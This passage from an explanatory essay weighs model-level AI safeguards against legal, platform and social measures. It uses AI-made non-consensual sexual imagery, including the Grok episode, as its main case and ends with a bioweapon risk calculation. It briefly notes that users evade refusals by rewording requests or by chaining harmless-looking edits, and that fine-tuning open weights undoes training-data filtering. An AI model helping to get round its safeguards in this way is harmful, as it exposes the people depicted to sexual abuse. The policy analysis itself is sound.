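Another objection is that causes go back without end. Rushed engineers can be traced to competition, competition to investors, and investors to the whole economic system, which no AI regulator can change. Kroll and colleagues' rule about tracing a defined loss helps here, as does the rule of stopping where another step back would prevent less harm for the same effort. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a more practical version of this objection, that an engineer who hears a call for "justice" may not know what to change in a training run.

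That is a fair criticism of some recommendations, but others aren't meant for engineers. A legislature can act on a proposal about liability without knowing how training works. Part of the trouble may be that the two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. The figure doesn't show which field is right, but it does mean that few people are in a position to turn a criticism of institutions into something an engineer can do.

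The strongest reply is that good institutions still need AI models that behave safely. Kroll and colleagues and the Knight essay both accept this. Tsoy's economic model shows how incentives and technical methods fit together. In one version of it, the level of safety an agency aims for is proportional to

√(b ÷ λ)

where b measures how much unsafe behaviour costs the agency and λ is the price of a unit of its own safety work. In the earlier example, the agencies aimed for a level of 10. If a government quadruples b through fines, they aim for 20. If researchers find a method that cuts λ to a quarter, they also aim for 20. Fines reduce the agencies' profits, while a cheaper method increases them, so companies will probably resist the fines and welcome the method.

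But a safety method only helps if someone wants to use it. If unsafe behaviour costs a company nothing, b is zero and the company won't pay for safety at any price. And if no known method makes an AI model safer, heavier fines won't either. They can only lead companies to stop using the model, which may be right for a dangerous model but wasteful for a useful one.

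## Sexual images made with AI as a test of both views

Someone with no technical skill can use AI to make a realistic sexual image of a classmate or a stranger from one photograph in a few minutes. Most of the people depicted are women and girls who never agreed to it. The two accounts of "upstream" point to different remedies. Upstream means the data that developers use to train image models if the order is one of production, but if the order is one of causes, it means the incentives that lead companies to offer such tools and the attitudes that lead people to use them.

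Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, trace AI-made sexual images back to December 2017, when Reddit users made fake nude pictures of celebrities with a face-swapping program. Those fakes took skill and often looked crude, but they still hurt the women in them. By April 2026, reported cases involved nearly 90 schools and 600 students worldwide. Some schools in Australia and South Korea now let students keep their photos out of the yearbook.

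Many victims are now private individuals. For *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), Cui, Wu and Zhang collected 24,105 sexual images and videos from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days in early 2026. About 56 percent showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier research. The comparison exaggerates the change because the main site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities.

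### The Grok episode

In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added photo editing to its chatbot, Grok. Grok answers in public on Musk's social network, X, so a user could reply to a woman's picture, ask Grok to undress her, and have the result appear under her post. According to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day.

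The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million, which it called a conservative estimate. An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so neither figure measures how many of the images were abusive.

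X at first blamed its users, and in a statement in early January it threatened to suspend people who prompted Grok for illegal images (Ars Technica, *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, 2026). On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and by 15 January X had told it that new measures would stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still make such images.

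Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 conversations from February and March, after the restrictions took effect, in which Grok had produced an image. They found a sexual image of a real person, apparently made without consent, in about 3 percent of them. Their definition was narrower than the one behind the January estimates, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the low share suggests that the restrictions worked fairly well, though they didn't end the abuse.

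This episode can be used to support both views of upstream. Only the company could change what Grok would produce, and that change probably prevented a great deal of harm. But the company launched the feature without that protection and added it after two weeks of bad publicity, when several governments were already investigating.

### Nine places to act

The measures below run roughly from the start of production to the attitudes behind the abuse.

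| Measure | Who must act | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Developers and their data suppliers | What an AI model is able to draw |
| Refusals | Developers and companies that run AI models | Which requests succeed |
| Bans on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photos | Legislators and regulators | Which products companies may offer |
| Pressure on app stores and payment firms | Apple, Google, card companies and web hosts | How easy the apps are to find, and how profitable |
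| Removal duties | Platforms, supervised by a regulator | How long an image stays online |
| School policy | Schools | What happens to pupils who make or share images |
| Criminal law | Police, prosecutors and courts | The risk to people who make or post images |
| Support for victims | Charities, platforms and health services | How much harm an image does |
| Norms about consent | Parents, teachers and friends | How many people want to make an image |

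### Training data and refusals

Removing abusive pictures from training data isn't enough to stop image models from generating new ones, because the models can combine elements from separate pictures. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual material, and several large companies have pledged to follow their recommendations.

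Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this idea with a harmless stand-in for the abusive images. The best automatic detector found 94 percent of the pictures of children, so it would still miss millions in a dataset of billions. Filtering gave limited protection when people could only send requests to the AI model, and none when they could download its weights and train it further. It also made the model worse at drawing ordinary things such as playgrounds. O'Brien and colleagues had more success filtering out dangerous biology, perhaps because a visual idea is easier to put back into a model than a body of precise facts.

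The history of image models makes a stronger case for acting early. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two releases from 2022. OpenAI filtered sexual content from DALL-E 2's training data, kept the weights private and checked both prompts and the resulting images. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released an open-weight model trained on poorly filtered web data, with a safety filter that users could switch off. Adapted versions became effective tools for abuse.

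The two releases differed in several ways, so comparing them can't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of keeping the weights private. But the comparison suggests that a few developers' decisions can shape abuse for years. In the 4chan study, one family of open models produced more than two-fifths of the images, and another produced about two-thirds of the videos.

Adding refusals is easier than filtering training data, and a company can tighten them within days, as X did. People get around them by rewording a request or by asking for a series of small edits that each look harmless, so Fontana and colleagues want safeguards that consider the whole conversation. Refusals also do little to stop people from making these images with open models.

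### Apps, stores and payments

Since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Act requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

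The ban covers more than nudification apps. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as abuse detection, before they offer an AI system in the EU. A provider could therefore break the law by offering a general chatbot without them, even if nobody designed it to undress people. It is too early to say whether the ban works. People who run websites from abroad may ignore it, and so may people who use models they have already downloaded.

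Of the 63 state laws on sexual images made with AI that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly target technology companies or tools. Among those five, Tennessee's law covers tools *designed* to make abusive images, while Arkansas's covers image generators that somebody has *used* to make them, if the generators lacked reasonable safeguards. An app built to undress people in photos that nobody has used yet could be illegal in Tennessee and legal in Arkansas. In May 2026 Minnesota banned services that undress people in photos, but its law doesn't cover the AI models behind them.

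App stores can act without a new law. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make people in pictures appear undressed. The apps had been downloaded more than 705 million times, though many people may have wanted them for other uses. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its store, according to an April report that Ding and colleagues cite.

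Web hosts and payment firms have similar power. An audit of 85 undressing websites found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. But sites that lose one supplier look for another, and some switched to cryptocurrency when card companies dropped them. When Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models elsewhere.

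### Removal, schools and criminal law

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such an image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) began enforcing the removal requirement on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the penalty as $53,088 per violation.

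An earlier audit of X suggests why a legal duty might help. In three weeks, X removed none of the intimate images that researchers reported as non-consensual sexual content, but it quickly removed those reported as breaches of copyright, which platforms already had strong legal reasons to act on. X was evidently able to remove such images, and the new law gives it a similar reason to do so.

But a removal duty takes effect only after somebody finds the image and reports it. Many people can see the image in the 48 hours allowed for removal, and a duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover slightly altered ones. The duty also doesn't help much when pupils send an image from phone to phone.

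A school can deal with that, because it knows both the victim and the culprit. It can separate them, punish the culprit and stop other pupils from passing the image on. There is little evidence about which school policies work. Letting pupils opt out of the yearbook removes one source of photos, but a classmate can still take a picture in the corridor, and potential victims have to give up their place in the yearbook to be protected.

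The evidence on criminal law is discouraging. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied two events. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual images, closed permanently on 5 May after a service provider dropped it.

To estimate what would have happened on three other sites without these events, they combined sections with other kinds of pornography into a weighted average for each site that had closely tracked its fakes section beforehand. If the fakes section later moved away from this average, the events might be the reason. The fakes section at one site gained about 737 more posts a week than expected, and 4chan's request board gained about 3,294 more. Activity didn't fall significantly on any of the sites.

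The study has limits. At the first site the rise began before the vote, around the time British online safety rules came into force. Some of the growth presumably came from former MrDeepfakes users, and the study can't show how total activity changed. It also ended in September 2025, more than seven months before the removal duty began, so it tested the threat of a law much more than its enforcement.

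Enforcement might work better if police concentrated on the most active producers. In the 4chan study, a small group made much of the material and taught newcomers to make it, and one person produced 780 items. But anonymity makes such people hard to find, and others may take their place.

### Support and norms

Support for victims can limit the harm after an image is made, though it can't prevent the image from being made. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people in which victims of image-based sexual abuse described distress, broken relationships and isolation. Services such as StopNCII keep databases that help companies recognise images people have reported, but not newly made ones. FTC (2026) guidance also suggests that platforms give each removal request a number so that victims can follow its progress. This would be a small improvement to a reporting process that victims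 have described as opaque and hostile.

Norms about consent are the furthest upstream in the order of causes. Changing them would work whichever tools people have, because someone who doesn't want to make an abusive image won't look for a tool without safeguards. In surveys, Americans already strongly oppose making and sharing such images, though some are more tolerant of viewing them. Disapproval alone hasn't been enough to stop people from seeking them. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, 86 percent asked for fake sexual images, and the posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. Lessons about consent may persuade a teenager who thinks of making these images as a joke, but they seem less likely to change someone who wants to humiliate his former girlfriend.

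### How the Knight essay divides the work

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay uses image-based sexual abuse as its worked example. It identifies three harms: the presence of real intimate images in training data, the creation of fake ones, and the circulation of both.

The essay would give much of the work on training data to the companies that assemble datasets, because they control where the pictures come from. One clean dataset also benefits every AI model trained on it. AI safety researchers make the same argument for working on training, and the essay applies it one step earlier, to the datasets. It adds that victims' organisations know better than developers what to look for.

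The essay accepts that developers are well placed to act against fake images, because the AI model's output is the harm. It recommends that victims' groups help define what counts as abuse and that outside auditors check the developers' work. It relies on victims to report images in circulation and on platforms to remove them. It also supports the voluntary promises that the Biden administration obtained from payment firms, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Microsoft for its search engine.

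So even a leading critique of model-centric safety leaves an important job to the developer. The essay differs from a model-centric plan mainly in who sets the standard and who checks the result. It chooses where to intervene based on who has the knowledge, independence and capacity to act there, and it doesn't estimate how much abuse each intervention would prevent. Voluntary promises bind only the companies that make them, which is a serious gap when people can download a model from a developer that promised nothing.

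### A calculation with two layers

A calculation with invented inputs can compare technical safeguards with social and legal barriers. Suppose 30 percent of attempts to make and share an abusive image use tools without safeguards, and the other 70 percent use tools whose safeguards fail 10 percent of the time. Social and legal barriers, such as fear of punishment or a platform's moderators, then stop half of the attempts that technical safeguards did not stop.

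The share of attempts that succeed is

[u + (1 − u) × s] × b

where u is the share using tools without safeguards, s is how often safeguards fail, and b is how often the social and legal barriers fail. With these inputs it is (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) × 0.50, or 18.5 percent.

| Change | Attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Safeguards fail half as often | 16.8% |
| Social and legal barriers fail half as often | 9.3% |
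| Half as many attempts use tools without safeguards | 11.8% |
| Safeguards fail half as often, but 35% of attempts now use tools without them | 19.1% |

Better safeguards achieve little here because, of every 37 attempts that the technology doesn't stop, 30 faced no safeguard. Social and legal barriers apply to all 37. The last row shows that better safeguards can backfire if they drive people to other tools. Measures that make those tools harder to find, such as pressure on app stores and on sites that host AI models, are much more effective.

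In this formula, halving barrier failures always works at least as well as halving safeguard failures. But the two may cost very different amounts. If the money that would halve safeguard failures could only reduce barrier failures from 50 to 45 percent, the two options would be almost equal, with about 16.7 percent of attempts succeeding either way.

If only 2 percent of attempts used tools without safeguards, the answer would reverse. Halving safeguard failures would cut the success rate from 5.9 percent to about 3.5 percent, while spending the same money on barriers would cut it only to 5.3 percent. So the case for working on AI models depends heavily on what share of people use tools without safeguards. The 4chan study suggests that the share is high on such forums, but it may be quite different among ordinary teenagers using popular apps.

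The formula also treats the two layers as separate, but competition could weaken both. A company that wants more users might loosen its AI model's safeguards and employ fewer moderators. If safeguards then failed 20 percent of the time and barriers 60 percent, 26.4 percent of attempts would succeed. Grok was an extreme case, because Musk's companies ran both the AI model that made the images and the network that displayed them. A fine can give a company a reason to strengthen both layers, which is an argument for acting on incentives, even if the resulting work takes place at the AI model. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue.

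### Why biological weapons are different

Halving the success rate of attempts at image abuse would roughly halve the number of victims. That would be a great improvement, though many people would still suffer. Images can do lasting damage, but platforms can limit their spread, and lawmakers can learn from one episode before the next.

An engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone could correct the mistake, so what matters is the chance that even one attempt succeeds. Suppose ten people a year try to make such a weapon with AI, independently of one another, and each has the 18.5 percent chance of success from the image example. (The real chance should be far lower, because a weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.) The chance of at least one success in a year is

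1 − (1 − 0.185)^10

or about 87 percent. If the social and legal barriers failed half as often, it would still be about 62 percent.

For the yearly risk to fall to 1 percent, each attempt could have at most about a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding. If 30 percent of attempts used tools without safeguards, the remaining barriers could fail at most about once in 370 times. If every tool had safeguards that failed 1 percent of the time, the remaining barriers could fail as often as once in ten times.

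That makes a much stronger case for acting before release, by filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data or keeping the weights of the most dangerous AI models private. A few unprotected tools could undo these precautions, and removing a file afterwards wouldn't help. Barriers outside the AI model still matter, but criminal penalties may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, so controls on materials and laboratories become more important.
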